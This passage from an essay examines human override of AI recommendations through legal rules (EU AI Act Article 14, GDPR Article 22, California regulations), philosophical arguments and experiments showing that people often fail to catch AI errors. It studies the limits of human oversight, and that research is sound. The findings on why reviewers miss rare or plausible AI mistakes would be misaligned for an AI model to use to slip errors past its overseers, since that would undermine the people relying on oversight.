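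Designers also leave some aims out of the system, such as respect for a patient's refusal of treatment. They can add that one once somebody thinks of it, but Gur's point about directives applies here too, because nobody can list all such cases in advance.

These are reasons to have the power to override, not to use it often. A pharmacist who gives the recommended dose 9,990 times out of 10,000 is just as accountable as one who often overrides the system. So someone can consistently hold that people should always be able to override a better predictor and should almost never do it. But people who have the power use it, and most of the bail judges made results worse when they did. Anyone who wants a permanent override for the sake of accountability has to accept some worse results or find a way to reduce them.

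Lazar (2024), in *Governing the Algorithmic City*, makes a more ambitious argument about systems that govern people, such as the platforms that decide what their users see. Suppose A has power over B, C and D and uses it for excellent ends. If nothing constrains A, the others still risk A changing course. And if they can't influence A's decisions, they are neither A's equals nor in charge of their shared life. Lazar therefore wants power, outside emergencies, to be exercised by the right holder and through the right procedures, as well as for the right ends. He thinks Facebook's Oversight Board lacks the authority to govern because Facebook created it unilaterally, even though its decisions often seem reasonable and procedurally impeccable.

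Lazar's argument applies much better to a system that decides who gets bail than to one that suggests antibiotic doses. It also doesn't directly justify a case-by-case override. He holds that authority has to come from the community through democratic procedures, and a legislature could use those procedures to adopt a bail algorithm that no judge may reverse. His argument more clearly supports a public power to hold whoever runs the system accountable and to get rid of the system.

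### Raz's independence condition

The independence condition in Raz's own theory of authority leaves room for decisions that people should make themselves, even when someone else would make them better. Raz revised and defended the wider theory in *The Problem of Authority* (2006). Kirby's *The Service Conception* (2017) explains that the condition mainly protects autonomy, which Raz understood as being part author of one's own life. Autonomous people help define what is valuable for them by taking up projects, commitments and relationships.

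A careers system with an excellent record of predicting which jobs people will still enjoy after ten years might recommend accountancy to a student who wants to be a nurse. Even if she would enjoy accountancy slightly more, choosing her own work has some value. The system's record also can't fully settle which job would be better for her, because committing herself to nursing is part of what would make it worthwhile.

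A vancomycin dose is different, because the pharmacist who chooses it isn't shaping her own life. The autonomy at stake is the patient's. He can decide whether to have the treatment at all, but if he has it, he presumably just wants the right amount. So the independence condition protects his refusal but gives the pharmacist no reason to prefer her own figure. Similarly, it matters little to a defendant that the judge decided for himself. The condition protects the person whose life the decision shapes, who is rarely the professional, so the common appeal to autonomy rarely supports professional discretion.

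The condition plausibly covers AI recommendations about whom to marry, which career to follow, how to vote or whether to accept a risky operation, but not dose calculations, fraud detection or reading scans. Many uses involve both kinds of question. A system may predict better than anyone which of two cancer treatments gives the longer survival, while the patient decides whether the extra months are worth the side effects.

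Even where the condition applies, it doesn't require anyone to reject advice. Kirby distinguishes autonomy as a value, which other reasons can outweigh, from a "principle of autonomy" in Raz's early work. Under that principle, people never give up the right and duty to act on their own judgment of what they should do, all things considered. A patient who asks for whatever the system recommends satisfies the principle, because he has judged that following the system is best. Raz thought accepting another's authority could be a wise way to exercise autonomy.

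The legal scholar Hugo Cyr, in *Artificial Intelligence, Government Decisions and Legitimate Authority*, extends the idea to governments. He argues that for some public decisions, being right matters less than making the decision ourselves, through a responsible moral agent who takes its meaning seriously. He calls such issues existential, as opposed to functional. A declaration of war seems a good example. Cyr adds that issues are existential only because people treat them that way, not by nature. That is probably true, but it would let officials excuse any bad record by calling the decisions existential. One check is whether the people affected would still want a human to decide if they knew the human would be wrong more often than the AI. Many citizens would still want this for a decision to go to war, but few patients would want it when their dose is being set.

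### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. High-risk systems include many that are part of regulated products listed in the Act's Annex I, such as medical devices, and many used in areas listed in Annex III, such as hiring, credit and policing. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the oversight rules as they stood in July 2026. Most of them concern what the provider must enable the overseer to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, such as understand the system's limits, interpret its output and spot anomalies.

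One clause deals with automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other information shows it to be wrong. Providers must enable overseers "to remain aware" of this tendency. This is a modest demand, since a person can know about automation bias and still have it, and the clause does not require anyone to show that awareness makes overseers rely on the system less.

Another clause requires that the overseer be able to decide, "in any particular situation", not to use the system, or to "disregard, override or reverse" its output. This power is much wider than the exception Raz considered, because the overseer doesn't need to have found any mistake, clear or otherwise. The clause also leaves open when she should use it. Some outputs can't be reversed. Once the vancomycin is in the patient's blood, the pharmacist can only treat the consequences, so a useful override has to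 come before the dose.

The overseer must also be able to interrupt the system with a "stop" button or something similar, and the system must halt "in a safe state". This is easy enough for a system that only recommends doses, as long as the pharmacists can still calculate them. It is harder for an AI-controlled infusion pump, because cutting off a drug partway through may be more dangerous than letting it run. A safe state for the pump might be running at the last rate a nurse approved.

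Article 14 goes further for remote biometric identification, such as a camera that matches passers-by against a list of faces. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. Suppose each checker wrongly confirms 20% of false matches and wrongly rejects 10% of true ones. If their errors are independent, both will confirm only 4% of the false matches, but they will also fail to confirm 19% of the true ones. That trade is sensible if acting on a false match means detaining the wrong person. The real benefit is probably smaller, because two people looking at the same blurred face will often make the same mistake. EU or national lawmakers can also lift the two-person requirement if they consider it disproportionate in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum, where a false match can do a great deal of harm.

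None of this applies yet, since *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* postponed the high-risk rules, partly because the technical standards were late. Article 14 will apply from 2 December 2027 to the systems in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to those in Annex I, which probably include the dosing system. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt unless their designs change significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 either way.

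### Article 22 of the GDPR and California's rules

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. AK Europa's *Digital Omnibus Package* (2026) describes this as a general ban with exceptions, such as when the decision is necessary for a contract or the person has explicitly consented. In those two cases, the organisation must still let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

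Article 22 of the GDPR applies only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing. In the *SCHUFA* case (2023), the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. So a decision may still fall under Article 22 even if a bank employee approves whatever the score implies.

The European Commission proposed in November 2025 to make automated decisions easier. The Council, which represents the member states, seems to have resisted, since EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) found that the Council's first compromise text appeared to drop the changes to the structure of Article 22. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reported that the Council agreed its negotiating position in October 2026, but Parliament had not yet agreed on its own. The existing Article 22 therefore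 remains in force.

California has taken a similar approach in privacy regulations that its regulator's board approved in July 2025. They cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making in significant decisions, such as those about jobs and loans. Businesses that already use such technology must comply by 1 January 2027. A tool falls outside the definition if there is enough human involvement. Under the test quoted by the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025), the reviewer must know how to interpret the output, review and analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. According to an article in the National Law Review, this work will probably fall to fairly senior staff.

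### A power to override and a duty to check

These rules require quite different levels of human involvement. The general override clause in Article 14 requires only that people be able to step in, so a hospital could comply even if its pharmacists looked closely at just one dose in a hundred. The rule on biometric matches requires two people to check every match before anyone acts on it. In California, a business can avoid the rules on automated decisions by having people review the outputs.

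A duty to check AI outputs requires a lot of staff time if people take it seriously. An employer that uses AI to screen 10,000 job applications would need about 833 hours to spend five minutes on each, or about 56 hours to spend 20 seconds on each. In either case, the employer might say that its staff had reviewed and analysed the outputs, and the quoted test sets no minimum time. Staff who spend five minutes on each application are close to redoing the screening by hand, while a 20-second check may achieve very little.

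The reasons for a human override that don't depend on accuracy mostly support giving people the power to override. If a patient refuses a dose, a pharmacist must be able to stop it, and if someone challenges a decision, a person must re-examine that case. Neither requires anyone to check every other case. The main argument for checking every output is that the checker will catch errors, so its strength depends on how good people are at catching them.

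### Green's criticism and two replies

Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 policy documents, including 23 proposed or enacted laws. Some policies only restrict decisions that an algorithm makes alone, while others require human input to be meaningful. Washington State, for example, lets agencies use facial recognition in high-impact decisions only with "meaningful human review". Green found that policymakers often appealed to rights and dignity but rarely cited evidence that human oversight protects them. When they cited research on how people use algorithms, they usually expressed doubts.

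He identifies two flaws. Most research suggests that people can't reliably do what the policies require of them, a claim the next section examines. As a result, the policies also make faulty systems look acceptable. Suppose a benefits agency wants to buy a fraud detector whose accusations are wrong one time in ten. When critics object, the agency replies that a caseworker will review every accusation. If the caseworker catches 30% of the wrong ones, 70 innocent people in every 1,000 accused will still face a fraud case. The promise of review lets the agency buy the detector without having to defend it, and later blame the caseworker for the errors.

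Green proposes that a government agency justify its use of an algorithm in writing before adopting it, with evidence that any human oversight works. The public would then have to review the justification and approve it through a democratic process. He doesn't conclude that governments should leave decisions to algorithms or stop using them.

Green's criticism applies to some grounds for an override more than others. He defines human oversight as judgment when the algorithm produces a particular output, so his evidence doesn't count against an appeal a month later, in which an official looks at new documents, and it has no bearing on a patient's right to refuse treatment. But it seriously weakens the argument from accountability. If nobody could have spotted the mistake in the 1,750 mg dose, it is unfair to make the pharmacist answer for it merely because she had an override button. The people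 who tested and bought the system should answer for it instead.

Johann Laux accepts that overseers may lack competence or have bad incentives, but he is more hopeful about oversight. In *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), he points out that democracies already plan for fallible officials by limiting terms of office, demanding reasons, having several people decide together and allowing others to review the result. He would design AI oversight on the same principles. The rule that two people must verify a biometric match is a small example. His approach seems right, but such safeguards require more people and time, and they help only if some of those people can recognise the error.

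In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price say a person may be there not only to catch errors but also to treat someone with dignity, take responsibility, slow things down or keep a service going when the machine fails. They agree that lawmakers too readily assume a person's strengths will make up for a machine's weaknesses. They call this the MABA-MABA trap, after old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". They want lawmakers to decide which jobs the person is there to do, and then to regulate the person and the machine together.

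This is a good reason not to remove people from a process just because they are poor at catching errors, but it doesn't justify a policy that promises to catch errors and fails. Catching errors and taking responsibility can also conflict. A hospital that wants its pharmacist to catch errors should let her concentrate on the few doses that look suspicious. If it wants her to take responsibility for every dose, it will have her sign them all, leaving her less time for the suspicious ones.

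### Whether liability favours following the AI

Professionals who can override an AI system also have to think about lawsuits. In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (2025), Michael Bernstein and colleagues asked American adults to act as jurors in a case about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer. In the brain-bleed case, about 56% sided with the patient when the radiologist had not used AI, 50% when an AI system had also missed the bleed, and about 73% when the AI had found it and the radiologist had disagreed. The pattern was similar for lung cancer.

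Suppose jurors treated the pharmacist the same way. She would lose in court half the time if she followed a wrong recommendation, and 73% of the time if she overrode a right one. If she cared only about losing in court, she should override only when she was more than about 59% sure that the system was wrong (73 / (50 + 73)). If she ignored the courts and cared equally about both kinds of error, the threshold would be 50%. The higher threshold may even be useful, since many people override too often. However, the experiment only covered missed diagnoses. A radiologist who accepts every AI warning to protect herself will send more healthy people for further tests, and they are much less likely to sue.

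An earlier experiment suggests that the push depends on what the AI recommends. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer gave 2,000 American adults a story in which a doctor accepted or rejected an AI system's advice and the patient came to harm. When the system had recommended standard care, people judged doctors who accepted the advice more favourably than those who rejected it. When it had recommended nonstandard care, people did not judge doctors who rejected the advice and gave standard care more favourably than those who accepted it.

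Real trials involve expert witnesses and instructions from a judge, and many cases settle, so we can't predict from either experiment what a court would do. Jurors would presumably be unsympathetic to a pharmacist who gave 17,500 mg of vancomycin because a computer recommended it. But if the results do carry over to real cases, fear of a lawsuit gives her good reason to follow ordinary recommendations and surprisingly little reason to reject unusual ones.

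## Whether people notice AI errors without checking every output

Green's case against oversight rules depends on the claim that people can't reliably catch an algorithm's mistakes. The claim also matters for Raz's possible exception, because letting people reject clear mistakes does little good if they don't notice them. We need to know whether someone who hasn't redone the task rejects wrong outputs more often than right ones.

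### Noticing errors and trusting less

Suppose the dosing system makes 1,000 recommendations and gets 100 of them wrong. A pharmacist rejects 5% of the wrong ones and 5% of the right ones. Then she reads a news story about an AI system that poisoned a patient, trusts the dosing system less, and starts rejecting 20% of both. She now stops 20 wrong doses instead of 5, but she also rejects 180 right doses instead of 45. She hasn't got any better at noticing errors, because the doses she rejects are still no more likely to be wrong than doses picked at random.

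Psychologists have found that after people see an algorithm make a mistake, they tend to ignore its advice more often, even when they have clear evidence that it predicts better than people do. This is called algorithm aversion. If a study reports only that people relied less on a faulty system, readers can't tell whether those people noticed its errors or showed algorithm aversion. The study also has to report how people treated the system's correct outputs.

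Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose using signal detection theory to distinguish sensitivity from response bias. Sensitivity is how well a person can tell wrong outputs from right ones. Response bias is how readily they report an error when they see some sign of one. The news story changed the pharmacist's response bias, but her sensitivity stayed at zero. Langer and colleagues apply the same analysis to unfair outputs, but there the overseer first has to choose a standard of fairness.

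The usual measure of sensitivity is d′ = Z(hit rate) − Z(false-alarm rate), where Z converts a rate into a distance along the normal curve, in standard deviations. Someone who rejects right and wrong outputs equally often scores zero. The reviewer discussed earlier, who flagged 60% of wrong recommendations and 5% of right ones, scores about 1.9. If she flags more cautiously but gets no better at spotting errors, she can cut her false-alarm rate to 1%, but her hit rate will fall to about a third. To keep her hit rate at 60%, she would need better evidence or more skill at spotting errors.

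### Call screeners in Allegheny County

The most encouraging evidence comes from a software fault in a tool that Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, introduced in August 2016 for the call screeners on its child abuse and neglect hotline, who decide which reports to investigate. The tool used public records to score each report from 1 to 20 for the risk that a child would later be removed from home or reported again. If the predicted risk of removal was very high, the tool labelled the investigation mandatory, and a screener needed a supervisor's approval to drop the case. Because of the fault, some database queries returned zeros instead of a family's history, so many scores were wrong, though most were close to what they should have been.

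*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examined 11,802 reports from before and after the tool was introduced, and compared the score screeners saw with the score the tool would have produced from correct data. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, screeners sent for investigation almost 60% of those whose score was too low, compared with about 30% of the others. The investigations supported these decisions, as social workers opened a case for more than half of the underestimated families they visited, but for only 15% of the others in that range.

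Screeners did less well with scores that were too high, and treated them differently only in the top range. They were only slightly selective, dropping 43% of the cases that the tool had labelled mandatory by mistake, compared with 34% of all the cases it labelled mandatory. Dropping some of the correctly labelled cases may also have been a good decision, since a screener can weigh factors that the tool doesn't include, such as a recent investigation of the same family.

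The screeners had information that the tool lacked. They had heard the call, and they could open the county's records, which still showed the family's real history when the tool counted it as zeros. They had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed.

That information explains the screeners' success, but it also limits what we can conclude from that success. A screener who ignored the score would have produced a similar pattern, because the underestimated families were at higher risk and she would have learned that from the call and the files. The screeners didn't ignore it completely, since the share they investigated among reports that correct data would have made mandatory rose from 58% before the tool to 71% afterwards. Most likely they formed their own view of each family and let the score shift it somewhat. This is close to what Lackey recommends, and it seems to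 have protected children, but it means the screeners still assessed every family themselves and could have done so without noticing that any particular score was wrong.

Screeners might have been able to check scores more quickly if the tool had listed its inputs. A screener who saw "previous reports: 0" for a family she knew had several could have rejected the score without estimating the risk herself. De-Arteaga and her co-authors think such a list might have exposed the fault, but it might also have persuaded screeners to trust the summary and stop opening the files.

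Human errors produced some wrong sentencing recommendations in Maryland. Research found that judges tended to discount recommendations that were mistakenly too harsh but were more likely to go along with mistakenly lenient ones for violent offences. Perhaps judges were better at catching errors they already had some reason to dislike.

### Radiologists given wrong suggestions

The county's fault was an accident, so nobody controlled which cases it affected. Researchers can get cleaner evidence by planting errors. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a scan looks. Each scan came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

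| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These figures are alarming, but they don't measure how much harm the wrong suggestions did. The study compared readings made with wrong suggestions to readings made with right ones, not to readings made without any suggestion, and the radiologists might have found some of those 12 scans difficult anyway.

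The table also shows that the radiologists rejected about a fifth of the right suggestions. The inexperienced ones rejected 20% of the right suggestions and correctly rated 20% of the scans with wrong suggestions. They may have rejected more than 20% of the wrong suggestions and then chosen another wrong rating, but there is little sign in these figures that they could tell which suggestions were wrong. The very experienced radiologists clearly could to some extent, since they rejected at least 45% of the wrong suggestions and only 18% of the right ones.

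In a smaller experiment, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers assessed 20 brain scans both with and without AI. Some of the AI's flags were false alarms, such as a harmless variation in a blood vessel. Inexperienced readers rated these scans as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only 7 of 30 with the false flags. Moderately experienced readers went from 18 to 14, and very experienced readers stayed at 19. Expertise seems to help a lot, but 30 readings per group are too few to conclude that it makes anyone immune.

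Experts may be more vulnerable when the AI fails to flag something. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an eye-tracking study of ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service. Their median detection rate for cancers that the AI missed was 71% when they worked alone and 39% when they had the AI's prompts. The readers seem to have taken the absence of a prompt to mean there was no cancer.

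Other experiments have found that wrong advice makes people less accurate. Jabbour and colleagues (2023) tested clinicians with a model they had deliberately biased, for example against elderly or obese patients. According to *An Exploratory Study*, the clinicians became significantly less accurate. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated diagnostic study of 223 healthcare professionals in which wrong AI recommendations lowered accuracy below the level people reached without AI.

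### Physicians given wrong advice by a language model

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial from the summer of 2025 in which 44 physicians in Pakistan each diagnosed six written cases. All had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate the models' output critically. One group could consult unaltered advice from ChatGPT-4o, while the other group's advice contained deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

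Physicians given the unaltered advice put the right diagnosis first 90.5% of the time, compared with 76.1% for those given the faulty advice. The 76.1% includes three cases in which the advice had no errors. If the second group did as well as the first on those, it was right about 62% of the time on the other three. So the errors substantially reduced accuracy, but the physicians did not always copy them. We can't tell how many errors they noticed, though, because they didn't have to consult the AI. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 30% of them never did. The trial also had no group without AI, so it doesn't show whether faulty advice made physicians less accurate than they would have been on their own.

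*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, September 2026) does include that comparison, and its results are less alarming. In the study, 13 family physicians held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. An AI assistant listened in and suggested possible diagnoses each time, but the physicians could see its suggestions in only about half of the consultations.

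When the assistant's leading suggestion was wrong, physicians who could see it gave the same wrong diagnosis 55.8% of the time. Physicians who couldn't see it gave the same wrong diagnosis 38.8% of the time. The gap of 17 percentage points is the best estimate of how much the display misled them, and it could be chance. Without the second figure, someone might have blamed the AI for all 55.8%. The assistant also helped overall, since the share of consultations in which the physician's list of up to three diagnoses included the right one rose from 62.3% to 74.6%. (The authors' affiliations include Medsys AI, the company that makes the assistant.)

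The 38.8% also matters because these cases were hard, and the physicians and the AI often chose the same wrong answer. People can hardly notice an error they would have made themselves, so an AI system whose mistakes look strange to people is safer to supervise than an equally accurate one whose mistakes look plausible.

Both trials used GPT-4o, a 2024 model that is far behind the best models of late 2026. Newer models could differ a lot in how often they make mistakes and in whether doctors find those mistakes plausible. The model's age matters less for the Pakistani trial, because the researchers planted the errors.

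We also shouldn't assume that people are unusually gullible about machines. Sánchez describes an experiment in which physicians received the same incorrect advice, attributed either to an AI system or to a human expert. The advice reduced their accuracy to a similar extent in both cases.

### Puzzles that are easy to check

In the medical experiments, people may have missed the errors because they had no quick way to check the advice. Logic puzzles are a better test of this. In the best-known example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents. But then the bat would cost $1.10 and the two together $1.20, so 10 cents is wrong. A person can see this with one addition, before working out that the answer is 5 cents, so the mistake is clear in Raz's sense to anyone who does the addition.

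*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three experiments with puzzles of this type and 1,372 participants. In the first, 121 people worked on seven puzzles alone, and 238 could consult a chatbot built on GPT-4o. The researchers secretly instructed the chatbot to give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random, and to explain it briefly.

People working alone got 45.8% of the puzzles right. Those with the chatbot got 71.0% right when it was set to be accurate and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong. They opened it on only about half of the puzzles. When they did, they rejected 20.2% of its wrong answers, which they could have tested in seconds, and 7.3% of its right ones. They showed some ability to tell wrong answers from right ones, but their d′ was only about 0.6, compared with 1.9 for the reviewer in the earlier example.

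Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny instead of reasoning for themselves. They distinguish it from sensible delegation, such as using a calculator. Access to the chatbot also raised participants' average confidence from 65.3% to 77.0%, and those who happened to receive more wrong answers from it were not significantly less confident. Participants who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its wrong answers, while those who did better on an intelligence test were less likely to.

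"Surrender" may be too strong a word for some of this. Averaged over both settings, people with the chatbot got about 51% of the puzzles right, slightly more than people without it, even though the chatbot was wrong half the time. Its wrong answers were also ones that many people would have given anyway. Someone who thinks the ball costs 10 cents and gets the same answer from a chatbot hasn't surrendered a better judgment. She could still have caught the error by quickly adding the two prices, but few people seem to have done that.

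The second experiment gave some participants only 30 seconds per puzzle. Without the time limit, those who consulted the chatbot rejected 25% of its wrong answers and 20% of its right ones. With the limit, they rejected 28% of the wrong answers and 33% of the right ones. Time pressure made them follow the chatbot less often, but it didn't make them better at choosing when to follow it. The change in how selectively they rejected answers could be due to chance, and some participants may have run out of time. In the third experiment, participants earned money for correct answers and learned after each puzzle whether they had been right. The payments and feedback improved their performance, but wrong answers from the chatbot still reduced accuracy.

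### Why wrong answers get through

Automation bias can take two forms. People may act on a wrong recommendation despite evidence against it, as the inexperienced readers did with false aneurysm flags. They may also fail to act because the machine has not alerted them, as with the missed cancers. The second form is harder to guard against because there is no alert to check.

A missing alert is also hard to learn from. Sánchez describes the Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of US hospitals used to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone had evaluated it independently. A later study of 38,455 hospital stays found that the model missed two-thirds of sepsis cases. Clinicians saw one patient at a time and got no alert whether the patient was well or the model had failed, so it took a large study to expose the problem. The problem is the same as with Hurd's calculator,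 but it occurred in real hospitals.

Seeing an answer first can also change how much evidence people need. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) showed 290 people sets of 16 words and asked whether a particular theme was present. Those who saw a recommendation from an AI that was right 70% of the time needed less evidence to say the theme was present than those without AI did. But they were no better at telling real themes from false ones, and their overall accuracy was about the same. Two groups of analysts could therefore have identical scores even if one made more false accusations and the other let more guilty people go.

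Benk and Miller treat this shift as a bias, but people without AI were very cautious, and a lower threshold might have suited the task. They also conclude that experts are as susceptible as novices, but they compared members of the public with different levels of knowledge about such puzzles. The radiologists' results suggest that professional experience offers some protection.

Fluent wording probably makes errors harder to notice, since a language model can explain a wrong answer as smoothly as a right one. Sánchez considers this plausible but found no study that tested it directly. Researchers could easily test it by giving people the same wrong answer in polished and clumsy versions.

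The evidence better supports a simpler explanation, that people defer more when checking is harder, as *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports. Unfortunately, the outputs that are hardest to check are often the ones people most wanted help with. But the puzzles suggest that even when checking is easy, people need something to prompt them to do it.

### Rare errors

The experiments made errors unusually common, with the AI wrong on 30% of the main set of mammograms and about half of the puzzles. Sánchez warns that figures from such tests don't carry over to real screening, where systems make far fewer mistakes. There is reason to expect people to do worse there, because they tend to miss what they are searching for, such as a weapon in luggage, more often when it rarely appears. AI errors also become rarer as the system improves, so the remaining ones may be harder to catch.

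Reviewers miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, partly because they get bored and their attention wanders. But even a perfectly attentive reviewer should let a larger share through, because an odd-looking dose is weaker evidence of a mistake when the system makes fewer mistakes.

Signal detection theory lets us estimate the size of this effect for the reviewer with a d′ of 1.9. We assume that right and wrong outputs look different to her in the way the standard model describes, and that she wants to minimise total mistakes across 10,000 outputs.

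| Share of outputs that are wrong | Wrong outputs | Best hit rate for her to aim at | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5,000 | 83% | about 4,100 |
| 10% | 1,000 | 42% | about 420 |
| 2% | 200 | 14% | about 27 |
| 0.2% | 20 | 1% | about 0.2 |

Her ability to tell wrong outputs from right ones is the same in every row. With the best system, she should reject almost nothing and will catch about one error in every 50,000 outputs. If missing an error is ten times as bad as rejecting a right output, she should reject outputs more readily, and she would catch about 55% of errors when 2% of outputs are wrong and 13% when 0.2% are. Either way, the share of errors she catches falls sharply as the system improves.

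So a low hit rate doesn't prove that a reviewer is lazy or biased, and telling her to be more vigilant may just make her reject more right answers. To catch more errors without doing that, she needs better sensitivity. Some errors are so blatant that the model hardly applies to them. A pharmacist who reads the number will reject 17,500 mg of vancomycin however rarely such doses appear, but after thousands of ordinary doses she may stop reading the numbers.

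### What helps and what it costs

One remedy is to have people decide before they see the AI's answer, so that it can't anchor them and they can use what they know that the system doesn't. But they then have to do the whole task, which loses most of the time savings the AI was meant to provide. A disagreement also doesn't show who is wrong, and when the system is more accurate than the person, the mistake is more often the person's.

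The measured benefits are modest so far. In the 2026 trial that *AI Consilium* summarises, physicians who formed an opinion before consulting the AI still didn't reliably beat the AI alone. Benk and Miller tested a related design that gave people tools for exploring the evidence but no recommendation. Participants using this design had a threshold close to that of people without AI. They took 48.5 seconds per decision, compared with 28.9 for people who got a bare recommendation, and were no more accurate overall.

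Confidence displays reduce the number of outputs people need to check closely. Suppose 200 of 10,000 outputs are wrong, and the system marks 1,000 outputs as uncertain, including 140 of the wrong ones. Errors make up 14% of the marked outputs, so they are no longer rare, and a person has time to examine each marked output closely. But the other 60 errors are among the 9,000 outputs presented as safe, where only about one in 150 is wrong and people have little reason to check.

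Displaying an AI system's confidence helps people notice errors only if the system tends to be less confident when it is wrong. A display would not help people using the chatbot in Shaw and Nave's experiments, which presented its wrong answers confidently. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) reports that both confidence scores and training have had inconsistent effects on people's ability to oversee AI systems.

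Explanations have a similarly mixed record. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a research review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time without AI and 87.7% with the AI's prediction. When the system also highlighted the parts of the image that had influenced its prediction, they were right 88.5% of the time, but this further gain could be due to chance. In Benk and Miller's experiment, people who got explanations and uncertainty cues along with the recommendation lowered their threshold the most, but were no better at telling real themes from false ones.

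An explanation can make an answer more convincing without making it easier to check. Sánchez suggests that AI has helped more in cancer screening than in open-ended diagnosis partly because screening results are easier to check. A radiologist can look at the spot a system marks on a mammogram, but checking a well-written diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one.

The screening results fit this idea. In MASAI, a Swedish trial with 105,934 women, AI-supported reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard reading by two radiologists, and cut the reading workload by 44%. Both groups had the same share of healthy women correctly cleared, 98.5%, so the extra detections didn't bring more false positives. But the trial wasn't designed to compare kinds of explanation, and Sánchez presents the idea as a hypothesis. The dermatology experiment by Chanda and colleagues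 gives the idea a little more support, since physicians who found that none of the cited passages backed an answer had a better reason to reject it than those who merely disagreed.

A useful explanation for the pharmacist would therefore be short. The date of the blood test and the patient's weight would let her catch an outdated result or a misplaced decimal point in seconds. Three paragraphs on why 1,750 mg is appropriate would take longer to read and might only reassure her.

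Training is the easiest remedy for organisations to say they have provided. Twenty hours of it did not protect the physicians in Pakistan from faulty advice, but all of them had taken the course, so we can't tell from the trial whether untrained physicians would have done worse. Teaching people that AI makes mistakes may mostly lower their general trust. Teaching them to recognise the mistakes a particular system makes seems more promising, because it could help them tell wrong outputs from right ones. Accountability may also help. De-Arteaga and her co-authors cite research in which people showed less automation bias when they had to answer for their decisions, which gives some practical support to the accountability argument for a human override.

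Experience in doing the task without AI has the strongest evidence of helping people notice AI errors. The very experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions best, and the call screeners had all learned to assess families before the tool arrived. De-Arteaga and her co-authors ask whether screeners hired afterwards would do as well. Sánchez reports a worrying sign from four Polish endoscopy centres, where 19 experienced doctors began using AI to find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of colonoscopies in the three months before AI was introduced, and in 22.4% of those they did without AI in the three months after.

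The study had no comparison group, and a change in the mix of patients could explain some of the fall. If the effect is real, though, hospitals would have to keep their staff practising without AI so that they can still catch its errors. Hospitals would then pay for some work to be done twice, and patients would get the less accurate judgment during practice unless someone compared it with the AI's before acting on it.

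## Clear mistakes by systems more capable than their users

Once a dosing system becomes far better than a pharmacist, even one who keeps in practice, its remaining mistakes may be too subtle for her to see, and some of its correct doses may look absurd. A strange-looking dose would then be weak evidence of a mistake. To test whether this happens, we need cases where somebody eventually established the right answer, so most of the evidence comes from games, mathematics and physics.

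### Strange answers that were right

In March 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo played five games of Go against Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world. Its 37th move in the second game pressed down on one of Lee's stones from the fifth line from the edge. Players had long thought that this gave away too much territory along the side, and commentators wondered whether the move was a mistake. AlphaGo estimated that a human player would have chosen it about one time in 10,000. AlphaGo won the game, which doesn't prove that the move was good, but professionals came to admire it and to try similar moves themselves.

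Three days later, in the fourth game, AlphaGo made a mistake on move 79, in reply to a brilliant move by Lee. Demis Hassabis, who led DeepMind, said that the program's estimated chance of winning stayed at about 70% until around move 87 before collapsing. AlphaGo then played several moves that looked pointless to the commentators, who were right this time, and it lost the game.

The fourth game also resembled, on a small scale, Hurd's calculator, which gets hard sums wrong without any sign of trouble. The program's own estimate showed no problem at move 79, and the obviously bad moves came only after the damage was done. Move 37 has no bearing on her objection, which concerns bad moves that look good, because it was a good move that looked bad.

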